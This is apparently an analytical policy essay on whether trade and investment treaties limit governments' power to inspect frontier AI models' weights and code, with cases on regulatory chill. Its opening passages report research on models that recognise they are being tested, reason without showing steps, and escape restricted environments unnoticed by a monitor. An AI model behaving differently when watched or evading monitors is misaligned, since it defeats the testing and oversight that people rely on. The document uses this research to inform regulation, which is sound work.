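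White-box tools can detect some of this. Anthropic had an investigator with such tools examine transcripts from its audits. In 43 per cent of them, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a particular choice the model made, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic published little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The United States could therefore argue that white-box inspection reveals the problem without measuring its effect. Canada could reply that an inspector who knows about the problem will at least not trust a clean result too much.

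Models can also now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. The same news report says that GPT-6 Astra, without showing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. This weakens another alternative the United States might suggest, letting inspectors read a model's written reasoning but not its code or weights.

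Another alternative is to release models and monitor what they do. AISI tested this in a simulation. It told models to break out of restricted computer environments while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

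AISI's own conclusions are more moderate than these numbers suggest, and it still considers monitoring useful. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI's summary of a May 2026 report, says that existing methods largely work well for today's models. It also warns that white-box methods depend on people being able to interpret what happens inside a model, which may not remain possible. But Canada would have to prove that black-box tests fall short of the level of protection it has chosen, not that they are useless, so it should state that level in the law.

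A harder US argument for Canada to answer is that voluntary testing is enough, because AISI learned all this without any law that compels access. Canada could cite the gambling case in reply. Voluntary testing, like a negotiation, has an uncertain result, because a developer can withdraw its cooperation or narrow its terms. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. The reviewers disclose that they had only the company's report to work from and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future, but a regulator could reasonably want access that doesn't depend on a company's permission.

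Canada would also have to explain why inspectors need source code as well as white-box access, and its case for this is weaker. The evidence from AISI and Anthropic is about models' behaviour and internal activity. Inspectors can study internal activity through a tool the developer runs, and USMCA's source code clause probably does not cover the weights. The United States could therefore accept everything AISI found and still object to handing over the inference code.

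Canada would need a separate reason to read the code. The best one is the risk of cheating, since the inference code determines which version of the model the inspectors test and what their tool reports. But inspectors would need to read only the relevant parts of the code, so a law that demanded all of it would be harder to justify as necessary.

This difficulty is smaller under the ARTs because their wording may cover weights as well as code. If it does, the evidence for white-box access supports exactly what the regulator wants, though no panel would weigh that evidence.

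### Only for high-risk models?

The legal scholars Mitchell, Let and Tang argued in 2023 that regulators should demand source code only in exceptional situations, where an AI system poses a high risk to public morals, public order, or life or health. They also advised regulators to state clearly what level of protection they want. Jones and colleagues quote this advice in their Oxford policy brief and reply that it would not be in the public interest for trade agreements to restrict inspection so severely, even if the exceptions allowed somewhat more of it.

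The reply is about what the rules should be and does not refute the legal advice. Even Irion has written that risk-based rules fit the general exceptions better than broad rules do. The disagreement matters less for frontier AI, because a law limited to the few most capable models already comes close to what Mitchell, Let and Tang recommend. It matters more for software that sorts job applicants or sets insurance prices, where regulators might want to read the code of thousands of ordinary products.

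The advice is circular, since officials may not know whether a model is high-risk until they have inspected it. They could use training compute or black-box test results to decide which models to inspect more closely. Both are imperfect, but a panel would be more likely to find deeper access necessary if inspectors had a reason to suspect the particular model.

Irion also warns that the lack of international standards for governing algorithms makes a defence riskier. Canada could not point to an agreed method, as a food inspector often can, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. The WTO's Appellate Body has been fairly lenient about such uncertainty. In the 2001 dispute over asbestos, it said a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. In a 2007 case about Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, it accepted that a government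 without figures can support its case with sound reasoning about future effects.

Brazil still lost, because it exempted tyres from its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur for reasons unrelated to health. A Canadian inspection law could fail for the same reason if it exempted a favoured ally's developers, or spared a local company with a dangerous model merely because the company earned little. Canada could defend an exemption for models that another government had already inspected just as thoroughly, if it offered every country the same terms.

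### Security at the WTO

WTO agreements have separate security exceptions, which do not require a government to apply its measures even-handedly. TRIPS has a security exception too, although it lacks general exceptions like those in GATS. A government may take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances. Under GATS, the action must relate to services that supply the military or to nuclear materials, or be taken in a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph covers action to meet a country's duties under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security.

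For decades governments avoided asking a panel what these words meant. The first ruling came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was stopping its lorries and trains from crossing Russian territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked the equivalent exception for trade in goods and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision.

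The panel disagreed, though Russia won the case. It held that the words "it considers" apply to whether the action is necessary but not to whether there is a war or an emergency, which a panel must decide. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly qualified.

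After that, the panel gave Russia much more latitude. A government may define its own essential security interests if it does so in good faith. Its measures need only be a plausible way of protecting those interests. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the government has to explain what it is protecting.

In 2020, a panel applying this light review still rejected part of Saudi Arabia's security defence. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar, and a pirate broadcaster was selling a Qatari company's sports channels to Saudi viewers. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could stop the Qatari company from hiring Saudi lawyers, because the aim was to end dealings with Qatar. It did not accept Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates, which had no connection with that aim. An AI regulator would face a similar question if it used a security law to collect model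 weights and then shared them with a local company.

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, saying that global overproduction was weakening industries its armed forces relied on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged the tariffs. In December 2022 panels ruled against the United States, finding that the overproduction was not an emergency in international relations because it was not comparable to war in its gravity. Another panel reached a similar conclusion that month about American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. The United States appealed them all to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals, so the rulings never became binding.

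The United States holds that no panel may review such a claim. It reads "it considers" as governing the whole sentence, including the list of circumstances, so a panel can only note that a government has invoked the exception. The panels' interpretation is more persuasive, because a list that each government could interpret as it liked would not limit anything. But the American view still matters in practice, since the United States can ignore a ruling it dislikes, while the consequences of doing so would be too serious for most other governments.

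### Clauses that leave more to the government

The security exceptions in Article 32.2 of USMCA and Article 29.2 of the CPTPP do not list the circumstances in which they apply. Each government may apply measures it considers necessary for "the protection of its own essential security interests", whether or not there is a war or an emergency. A panel that followed the reasoning in the Russian case would therefore have much less to review.

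A tribunal could probably still ask whether the government was acting in good faith. The International Court of Justice took that approach in 2008, when France relied on a similarly worded clause to refuse to send Djibouti a judicial file. If a Canadian minister had told Parliament that an inspection law would help Canadian AI companies catch up, Canada would struggle to present the law later as a security measure. The term "essential security" must also have limits, and an audit of whether hiring software treats women fairly would probably fall outside them.

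The table gives a rough estimate of how well a peacetime inspection law would fit each wording. The EU's agreement with Britain has a list much like the WTO's, so it belongs in the first column.

| Danger the inspectors look for | WTO-style clause with a list | USMCA and CPTPP |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Doubtful, though UN duties may help | Strong |
| Help with cyberattacks | Doubtful, unless there is a crisis with a likely attacker | Strong |
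| Loss of control | Weak | Fairly strong if the government explains the threat |

**Biological weapons** are an obvious security concern, but the list in GATS mentions only nuclear materials. A government might have a stronger case under the paragraph on United Nations duties. In 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 required every country to control technology that could help terrorists and other private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution covers technology on a country's own control list, so a government could add models with certain abilities to its list and inspect them under that duty. A complainant would reply that the resolution does not mention AI or require anyone to inspect a general-purpose chatbot before release.

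**Cyberattacks** may fit the list during a conflict. A European government could argue that Russia's war against Ukraine is an emergency, that Russian hackers are attacking its power stations, and that it inspects models to keep them from helping the hackers. That is plausible enough for the lenient part of the test. But a permanent law looks less like action taken in an emergency. The government would have a better case if the law needed renewal every year or two.

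**Loss of control** fits the WTO's wording worst. The panel in the Russian case included law and public order at home among a state's essential security interests, so a model that escapes its developer's control could threaten such an interest. But the danger would come from a company's own product, and there might be no emergency between countries. The argument would be much easier to make after a serious incident that crossed borders. USMCA and the CPTPP do not require such an emergency. Under them, Canada could cite the Mythos 5 incident and AISI's tests and say honestly that it considered inspection necessary.

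The American position would then help Canada. To challenge an inspection of OpenAI, the United States would have to ask a USMCA panel to review another country's security decision, which it says panels must never do. But the United States could also retaliate with tariffs on Canadian goods and call them a security measure, and by its own reasoning no panel could review those either.

### Investment treaties

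Exceptions that protect a government from other governments' claims do not always protect it from investors' claims. The general exceptions in USMCA and the CPTPP do not apply to their investment chapters, though the security exceptions cover the whole of each agreement. So if SoftBank brought a CPTPP claim over British inspections of OpenAI's London subsidiary, Britain could argue that it was protecting its essential security, but could not rely on the exception for public order.

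The security exception in KORUS is unusually favourable to governments. A footnote provides that if a government invokes the exception in an arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". South Korea could therefore defeat an American developer's claim over a weight escrow law just by invoking it. It might hesitate, because the United States could do the same to Korean investors, and because calling the inspection of an ally's companies a security matter could damage relations.

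Many bilateral investment treaties have no general or security exceptions. A government sued under one of them has to argue that it did not break the treaty, for example because its law was a fair use of its police powers. Lightfoot and colleagues find that bans and exclusions on national security grounds are a recurring cause of technology disputes. One of the newest is over Canada's June 2025 order that Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, close its Canadian business. According to White & Case, Hikvision has challenged the order in a Canadian court and threatened a treaty claim.

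A government may have to compensate an investor even when a treaty exception permits its law. Colombia banned mining in a high-altitude wetland, which stopped a gold project belonging to the Canadian company Eco Oro. The treaty between Canada and Colombia provided that nothing in it prevented measures necessary to protect life or the environment. In 2021 a tribunal decided that this exception allowed Colombia to keep the ban but did not excuse it from compensating the investor. Canada had argued against that reading. The tribunal later awarded Eco Oro no damages, but its reasoning is a concern for regulators who expect an exception to rule out compensation.

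### When security is only part of the motive

Two awards against India show what can happen when a government has mixed motives. In 2005 Antrix, an Indian state-owned company, agreed to lease satellite spectrum to Devas, an Indian company that had foreign investors and planned to sell broadband. The government had the contract cancelled in 2011, saying it needed the spectrum for the armed forces, but also for railways, other public services and social needs.

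The investors brought claims under different treaties. Those from Mauritius relied on a treaty that preserved India's right to take action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests". In 2016 a majority of the tribunal hearing their claim found that security accounted for 60 per cent of the decision, because India had set aside about that share of the spectrum for the military. India therefore owed compensation for only the remaining 40 per cent. The tribunal later set that compensation at about $111 million.

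Deutsche Telekom, a German telephone company that owned part of Devas, brought its claim under India's treaty with Germany. That treaty allowed restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. In 2017 the tribunal rejected India's security defence altogether, because India had not shown that it needed to cancel the whole contract to protect its security. The tribunal later awarded Deutsche Telekom about $93 million.

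The difference in wording explains part of this split, but the two tribunals also took different approaches to the same cancellation. An escrow law could raise the same problem. Suppose a government used deposited weights both to test for dangerous abilities and to help a national laboratory build its own models, and a developer proved a loss of $100 million. A tribunal that followed the Devas approach might estimate how much of the law served security and reduce the damages accordingly. One that followed Deutsche Telekom might ask whether security required the deposit at all, and award the full amount if it did not. A government could avoid this problem by using the weights only for safety.

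Tribunals can also defer to governments. White & Case points to *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020), in which an Egyptian company complained that Canada had blocked it on security grounds from taking voting control of a Canadian mobile operator. The tribunal largely deferred to Canada's judgment.

### The plea of necessity

If no treaty exception applies, a government can still plead necessity under customary international law, but it will rarely succeed. Under the usual version of the rule, set out by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, the government's action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously harm an essential interest of other countries. The plea also fails if the government helped to cause the danger.

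Argentina's experience shows how unpredictable the plea is. During its financial collapse in 2001 and 2002, Argentina froze the prices that foreign-owned utilities could charge and ended their link to the dollar. Investors brought dozens of claims. In 2005 the tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* rejected the plea because Argentina had other options and its own policies had contributed to the crisis. A year later the tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* excused Argentina for about 17 months of the crisis, relying mainly on a security clause in the US-Argentina investment treaty, which had also applied in *CMS*.

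A routine inspection law would almost certainly not qualify for the necessity defence in customary international law. The defence requires that a measure be the only way to protect against the danger, and inspection is one of several ways to reduce the risk from AI. The defence is also unavailable to a state that contributed to the danger, as a government might have done if it had subsidised the developer's data centres.

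The requirement of imminence is even harder to meet. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Hungary's decision to abandon a dam on the Danube that it feared would damage drinking water. The court said a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if its distance does not make it less certain. Experts who take catastrophic AI risk seriously do not usually claim that a catastrophe is certain.

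A government might meet every condition in an emergency, for example if it seized a developer's servers to stop a model that was copying itself onto other companies' computers and attacking hospitals. The excuse would last only as long as the danger, and the government might still have to compensate the developer for its losses.

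## Has the threat of trade or investment action weakened regulation before?

Yes, but few cases are well documented, and tariff threats have sometimes worked faster than legal claims. European trade officials narrowed part of the AI Act before the Commission published it. Hamburg loosened a power station's environmental permit while the station's owner was claiming €1.4 billion from Germany. Canada dropped a tax on digital companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Other governments have faced similar pressure and kept their rules.

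Regulatory chill occurs when a government delays, weakens or abandons a regulation because of actual or feared treaty claims or trade retaliation. Officials may avoid a measure before anyone has objected to it. A government may retreat from a measure after a company or another government threatens action. Governments may also hold back a measure until a tribunal has ruled on a similar one elsewhere.

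It is hard to prove that these threats weakened regulation. A rule that officials drop while drafting it seldom leaves a public record, and ministers have little reason to admit that a foreign company changed their minds. A government that retreats in public is usually also under pressure from voters, local businesses or its own courts, and one that waits for a ruling may have wanted an excuse to wait. Measuring this chill would require knowing what each government would have done without the treaty.

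Governments wanted some regulatory chill when they signed these treaties. If a trade lawyer persuades a ministry to stop favouring local companies in a safety law, the public loses nothing. The worry is that governments will also weaken or drop rules they could lawfully have kept.

### The edits to the AI Act

The case closest to AI inspection involved no known threat. In early 2021 the European Commission's trade department asked for the draft AI Act to give narrower access to source code, so that it would fit the EU's new trade agreement with Britain. Bertuzzi's *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* (2023), published by the news site Euractiv, reports on the internal papers, which Irion obtained through a freedom of information request.

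The main document is a note dated 9 April 2021. Most Favoured Nation reproduces Euractiv's description of it. The Commission's draft gave national authorities and notified bodies, the independent auditors that certify products under EU law, "full" access to the source code of high-risk AI systems. The trade department asked its colleagues in digital policy to delete the word "full" in both places. It also wanted the text to let auditors see code only to assess whether a system complied, and to bind auditors and authorities to confidentiality. The Commission made all these changes before publishing its proposal later that month.

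The table shows what happened to access to the code of high-risk systems.

| Text | National authorities | Notified bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Draft before the note | "Full" access to source code | "Full" access to source code |
| Published proposal, April 2021 | Access on a reasoned request, if necessary to assess compliance | The same |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | The same, but only if tests and documents have proved insufficient | No express access to source code, but access to the trained model and its parameters if other means have failed |

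National authorities therefore kept most of the power. The missing word could still matter, because the European Commission's current text of Article 74 gives authorities "full access" to documentation and training data but only "access" to source code. A developer could argue that legislators intended the difference, and that it only has to show the relevant parts of its code.

The reported papers do not connect the later changes to trade. Gross's *Proposal for AI Act* (2021), a Commission official's slides for member states, lists a reasoned request and necessity as the conditions for seeing code, so legislators must have added the rule about exhausting other tests after October 2021. Ordinary lobbying could explain the addition. Newman's *BSA Voices Concerns Over Source Code Access* (2024) reports that BSA, which represents large software companies, warned in a 2023 position paper that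 access could "jeopardize key trade secrets". *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), by the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, asked the EU to remove the source code provisions, but Article 74 still contained its provision in July 2026.

The slides also suggest that the Commission was thinking about more than Britain, since they describe the conditions on source code as "in line with ongoing international negotiations". The EU was then seeking a source code clause at the WTO, but negotiators eventually left it out of the agreement. If those talks influenced the wording, the EU wrote its law partly to fit a commitment that it never made at the WTO.

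The documents don't show what the digital policy officials would have written on their own. EU laws often require officials to show necessity and protect business secrets, so the drafters might have added these limits anyway. The trade department may also have been responding to Irion. According to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021), Irion had presented a study on the conflict between source code clauses and AI regulation to the Commission on 26 January 2021.

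Some accounts claim more than the reported edits support. Auffret (2023), in *Civil society proposals to reconcile trade rules*, writes that the narrowing makes it "very complicated" for authorities to protect citizens. Jones and colleagues say the EU had to reduce its regulatory ambitions, but they cite only the Euractiv article for this. The edits described there put conditions on access but did not remove it.

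Whatever effect the trade department had in 2021, the EU later gave itself much wider powers over frontier models under Article 92, even though the clause with Britain was still in force.

The public learned about the edits only two years later, and other documents took even longer to come out. In April 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked for everything the trade department had sent or received about the AI Act. It got an answer in August, after complaining to the EU's ombudsman. The Commission identified 14 documents, released three in full and withheld two entirely, saying that disclosure could weaken its position in trade talks. It released more of them in September 2024, when the AI Act was already law, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*. If officials had dropped the source code article before drafting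 it, there might have been no documents to request.

### Officials who check for trouble in advance

Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott, legal scholars at York University in Toronto, tried to get around this secrecy by interviewing 51 policy insiders, mostly current or former officials in environment and trade ministries and mainly in Ontario. They summarise the results in IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*.

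Their interviews show that checking for treaty problems had become routine. A lawyer in an Ontario ministry reviewed up to four proposals a year for trade compliance. In another large province, a team of about a dozen people did hundreds of reviews a year. A former adviser to Ontario's cabinet said that a substantial risk of a billion-dollar lawsuit would have "a huge impact on the decision". The adviser also thought that most ministers would deny that treaties had deterred them from regulating, because officials would have changed or dropped the risky proposals before ministers saw them.

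The threat of a treaty claim did not always stop regulation. Several interviewees said Ontario went ahead with its 2008 ban on using pesticides to improve the look of lawns and gardens despite the threat of an investor's claim, though most of them doubted the ban would have passed without overwhelming public support. Interviewees also disagreed about how much money it takes to worry a government. Some called a C$15 million settlement "pocket change", while a former environment official said it was a lot for a ministry.

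Van Harten and Scott conclude that investor claims do cause chill. The interviews are good evidence that governments screen their proposals, but weaker evidence that screening makes rules worse. The interviewees were not a random sample, and the summary does not show how many measures officials weakened or whether those measures would have broken a treaty. Some interviewees also suspected that trade officials used legal risk to oppose environmental policies they disliked. If so, the treaty was only part of the reason for any weakening.

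Christine Côté reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Chilling Effect?* (2014), a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics. Côté found no convincing evidence of chill in Canadian health, safety and environmental regulation, and many regulators knew little about investment claims. Both findings can be true if specialist lawyers do the screening and other officials never hear about it. Still, if treaties were blocking many rules, more regulators would probably have noticed.

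Berge and Berger's statistical study *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation* (2021) helps to explain why some governments react more than others. It combined two datasets to see how governments regulated after investors had brought claims over environmental measures. Claims had a stronger negative relationship with later regulation in countries with capable bureaucracies than in countries with weak ones. Although a rich country can better afford to lose, a ministry can only avoid a legal risk if somebody there has noticed it, and capable bureaucracies employ lawyers to do that.

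The result is a correlation, and the events that provoke a claim may also change a government's policy. It is still relevant to AI because the governments most likely to inspect frontier models, such as those of the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan, all have capable bureaucracies.

Ministers occasionally admit that they avoided a policy because it might lead to a trade or investment claim. In 2021 New Zealand's climate minister, James Shaw, said the country could not become a full member of an international alliance to phase out oil and gas because doing so would clash with its investment commitments. Tienhaara, Thrasher and colleagues estimated in *Investor-state disputes threaten the global green transition* (2022) that investors could claim up to $340 billion if governments cancelled oil and gas projects to meet climate goals. The estimate does not measure how many policies governments have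 changed for fear of such claims.

### Governments that gave way

Canada gave way in one of the first big cases under NAFTA, USMCA's predecessor. In 1997 it banned importing MMT, a fuel additive, or trading it between provinces, because it suspected that MMT damaged cars' pollution controls and people's health. Ethyl, the American company that made MMT, claimed $251 million. In July 1998 Canada lifted the ban and paid Ethyl about $13 million. A former trade official told Van Harten and Scott that the claim "really spooked officials", who came to fear that Canada would lose every such case.

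Alberta had also challenged the ban under an agreement on trade between the provinces, and a domestic panel ruled against the federal government a few weeks before the settlement with Ethyl. Canada might therefore have lifted the ban even if Ethyl had never filed its NAFTA claim.

In 2008 Hamburg's environment authority allowed the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall to build a coal-fired power station on the river Elbe, but strictly limited the cooling water the station could take, to protect fish. Vattenfall said the limits made the station uneconomic. In 2009 it filed a claim against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty, and it challenged the permit in a local court. A settlement in 2010 ended both cases. Germany paid no damages, but Hamburg issued a new permit with looser limits. It is similarly hard to tell how much the treaty claim contributed to this retreat, because the local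 court case was also putting pressure on the city.

In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Germany had authorised the power station without properly assessing its effect on protected fish. Hamburg had therefore relaxed a permit that was already too weak under EU law. Few cases offer clearer evidence of a retreat, because the original limits, the claim and the looser limits are all on record. But because there was also a local lawsuit, nobody can say how much of the change was due to the treaty.

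Host governments cancelled about 24 per cent of a set of regulations that investors had disputed since 1987, according to *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen, 2020), a draft of a study later published in *International Studies Quarterly*. Investment treaties do not oblige a government that loses a dispute to cancel the regulation. The figure does not show how many of the cancelled regulations the governments would have dropped anyway, and it leaves out regulations that governments withdrew before a dispute began.

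According to the study, multinational companies have unusual leverage when their operations in the host country are deeply integrated into global supply chains. An AI developer whose model is used by a country's banks, hospitals and software companies might have similar leverage, though it would come from customers rather than suppliers.

### Waiting for the tobacco rulings

New Zealand is the best example of a government delaying regulation because of legal challenges to another country's law. In February 2013 it announced that it would require plain packaging for tobacco, but would hold off until the outcome of the challenges to Australia's law was clearer. Its bill had a first reading in February 2014 and then stalled. Parliament passed it in September 2016, nine months after an investment tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia, without waiting for the WTO case against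 Australia to end.

New Zealand's delay was a choice, because Ireland and Britain faced much the same uncertainty and still approved plain packaging in March 2015, before either the investment tribunal or the WTO had ruled. New Zealand had fewer resources for a long legal fight, but it also had a much closer model to learn from in Australia, and some of its politicians may have been happy to wait.

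Moehlecke looked for the same effect across countries in *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2019). According to PoliSciData's summary, both developed and developing countries delayed tobacco policies because of investment disputes, but the policies they delayed varied by country. The summary describes companies' power as real but limited. That fits New Zealand, which postponed plain packaging but kept raising tobacco taxes.

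Philip Morris took Australia and Uruguay to investment tribunals over their tobacco laws, and both governments won and kept the laws. Their wins show that a determined government can resist. They also made it easier for others to follow, and more than a dozen countries have since adopted plain packaging. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philip Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) treats the results as a defeat for critics who had presented the cases as perfect examples of chill. But the wins do not show that there was no chill, since New Zealand waited years to adopt plain packaging and its smokers went on buying branded packets in the meantime.

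Uruguay nearly weakened its tobacco rules in 2010, a few months after Philip Morris filed its claim. The government considered shrinking the health warnings on cigarette packets and letting companies sell several versions of a brand again. It kept its rules after protests from health campaigners and an offer of help from Michael Bloomberg's foundation, which later paid for part of the legal defence. A small country without such a donor might have weakened its rules.

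Governments can also face large legal bills when they win. Australia spent almost A$24 million defending itself against Philip Morris's investment claim and recovered only about half, even though the tribunal never ruled on whether plain packaging was lawful. In a dispute over AI inspection, if a developer could prove that an unlawful eight-week delay had caused a loss of $31 million and had a 10 per cent chance of winning, the government's expected payment would be about $3 million. Australia's legal bill was several times that amount. A finance ministry might therefore worry more about the cost of the case than about losing it.

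### Tariff threats

A government can threaten tariffs without a tribunal or even a plausible legal argument. Canada's digital services tax shows how much difference this can make. The tax took 3 per cent of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and most of those companies were American. In August 2024 the Biden administration formally objected by requesting consultations under USMCA, but Canada kept the tax.

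On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, President Trump ended trade talks with Canada because of the tax and promised new tariffs. On 29 June Canada announced that it would not collect the tax and would repeal it, which ten months of treaty procedure had not made it do. Canada gained little from the concession. Talks resumed, but on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods not covered by USMCA from 25 to 35 per cent.

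Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, which makes it unusually easy to threaten. Other governments' responses have varied. India abolished a 6 per cent levy on online advertising in April 2025, while negotiating with Washington. Britain kept its digital services tax in its deal with the United States the next month. France introduced its own in 2019 and kept it even after the first Trump administration announced 25 per cent duties on $1.3 billion of French goods. The United States then suspended those duties.

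The American threats of 2025 also covered regulation. In August President Trump warned countries with digital taxes or rules on digital services and markets that they could face extra tariffs and limits on their access to American chips. According to PYMNTS, American negotiators asked the EU not to enforce the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest platforms, against US companies while the two sides discussed how to apply it. In December the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU did not change its approach, and named the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets.

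The EU has kept its digital competition law and its rules on online content, and has continued to fine American companies. But trade pressure affected its timing at least once. According to press reports, the Commission held back a fine on Google at the start of September 2025 after its trade commissioner objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The EU seems to have yielded more on climate policy, where MLex judged that the United States was succeeding in limiting how far EU rules apply to American companies.

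### Pressure on AI law

The AI Act has faced American pressure as well. The EU kept the Act's bans on the most harmful uses of AI even though President Trump had warned of retribution, according to GRIP's *EU sticks to AI Act provisions banning ‘unacceptable risk’ from technology*.

There was more doubt about the code of practice that tells developers of general-purpose models how to comply with the Act. In March 2025 Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, and other former negotiators protested that a new draft had made some risk checks voluntary, including those for threats to democracy. Fortune (2025) reported that Benifei hoped the drafters would reverse the changes after meeting them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had insisted that the EU applied its rules fairly to companies from every country. In April the American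 mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

The final code, published in July 2025, still requires developers of the most capable models to assess four dangers, including help with biological weapons and loss of control. The disputed changes mainly affected checks for social and political harm, so they are weak evidence that trade threats weakened the rules on catastrophic risk. Developers had also lobbied for a lighter code, and European leaders wanted their own AI companies to grow. Outsiders cannot tell how much these pressures, rather than fear of tariffs, led to the changes.

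The same problem affects the EU's decision in 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The EU was simplifying many digital laws after businesses complained that red tape stopped them from competing with American and Asian rivals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. European companies wanted the delay too, though critics said Europe was caving in to large technology companies.

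The postponement did not change the timetable for frontier models, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that it did not affect the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models. These are the powers in the Act that most directly affect American developers, so they would have been an obvious target if Washington had been able to dictate changes.

The United States also has fewer ways to carry out a sudden threat than it had in June 2025, because the Supreme Court has since struck down the tariffs imposed under the emergency powers law. Section 301 of the Trade Act, the most likely substitute, is slower because it requires an investigation. The 2019 investigation into France's digital tax took nearly five months to reach its findings. Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 allows duties of up to 50 per cent on countries that discriminate against American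 commerce, but no president had used it by the end of 2025, and using it would probably prompt a court challenge.

An investigation gives the other government time to prepare, find allies or amend its law. The United States also has to explain publicly what is unfair about the inspection, which could be awkward because the administration has asked the leading developers to hire external safety auditors. The administration could still object to foreign officials seeing the weights of American models, or to a law that covered only American companies.

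### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

The evidence on investor claims is the hardest to apply to frontier AI, because American developers cannot bring such claims against Britain, Japan, Canada or most of western Europe. British ministers have little reason to fear a claim like the one Philip Morris brought against Uruguay, except perhaps from a developer's foreign shareholders. Ministers in South Korea or Singapore would have more reason to fear one.

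What happened inside the Commission in 2021 could easily happen elsewhere, because it took only one trade clause and one department whose job was to protect it. Canada and Japan have made source code promises that do cover American developers, and both have skilled trade lawyers. If a Canadian ministry proposed an inspection law, those lawyers would probably ask for narrower access to code before Parliament or the public saw a draft. Their changes might improve the law by adding clear conditions and good secrecy rules, or they might make it unusable for inspectors.

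Past tariff threats are also a good precedent for frontier AI, because most frontier developers are American and many of the governments that might inspect them depend on American trade. A handful of companies can agree on a request to the US government more easily than thousands can. They can also withhold products without the government's help, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept new multimodal models out of the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. If a government softened an inspection law after a company threatened to do the same, an observer could easily mistake commercial pressure for the effect of a treaty.

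Regulatory chill will probably be weaker for AI inspection than it was for tobacco and fossil fuels. Plain packaging was meant to reduce cigarette sales, and a phase-out of oil and gas would end a business. An AI developer that passes an inspection can still sell its model, and the inspection may reassure its customers. The developer therefore has less to gain from a long fight with a regulator, particularly if its own executives have called for oversight.

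However, delay would do more damage in AI. New Zealand's plain packaging bill took 31 months to get from its first reading to its last, but the cigarettes on sale changed little in that time. If developers replaced their leading models every six months, a government that waited 31 months for a ruling on another country's inspection law would let five generations of models go uninspected.

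## How could laws and treaties be written to leave room for inspection?

A government can remove most of the treaty risk from an inspection law by drafting it carefully, and most of the changes reduce safety only slightly. Careful drafting helps much less under an ART, because it forbids a government from demanding access to technology at all.

### A careless law under four treaties

Norland is an imaginary CPTPP country whose parliament is considering a law on frontier AI. Under the bill, nobody may sell a model there until inspectors have tested it with white-box access and read its inference code. The minister may appoint any person or company as an inspector, and the inspector may run the tests on any computers. The developer must also leave a copy of the weights and the inference code with an escrow company in Norland's capital before release, and report every large training run a month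 in advance. The bill applies these duties to foreign developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations, but to local developers only above 10^26, and it gives nobody a right to appeal.

The table assumes that the developer comes from the treaty partner, sells a mass-market chatbot and has a subsidiary in Norland. The USMCA column covers only a source code clause like USMCA's, and the last column covers a bilateral investment treaty with no ban on forced technology transfer. The ratings are the author's judgment of how strong a challenge would be, without considering any exception Norland might invoke for public safety or security. No panel or tribunal has tested them.

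| Duty | CPTPP | USMCA-type clause | ART | Typical investment treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box testing before release | High: "condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" | High: only "to the regulatory body" and for a "specific" inspection | High: "provide access to a particular technology" | Moderate: "fair and equitable treatment", since nobody can appeal |
| Weight escrow | High: "a person in its territory", which describes the escrow company | High: "transfer of, or access to, source code", because of the inference code | High: "transfer" of "proprietary knowledge" | Moderate: "full protection and security", if the weights leak |
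| Reports of training runs | High: "no less favourable", because of the two thresholds | Low: the figures are not "source code" | High: "discriminate against U.S. digital services" | Moderate: "no less favourable", if the developer can show a loss |

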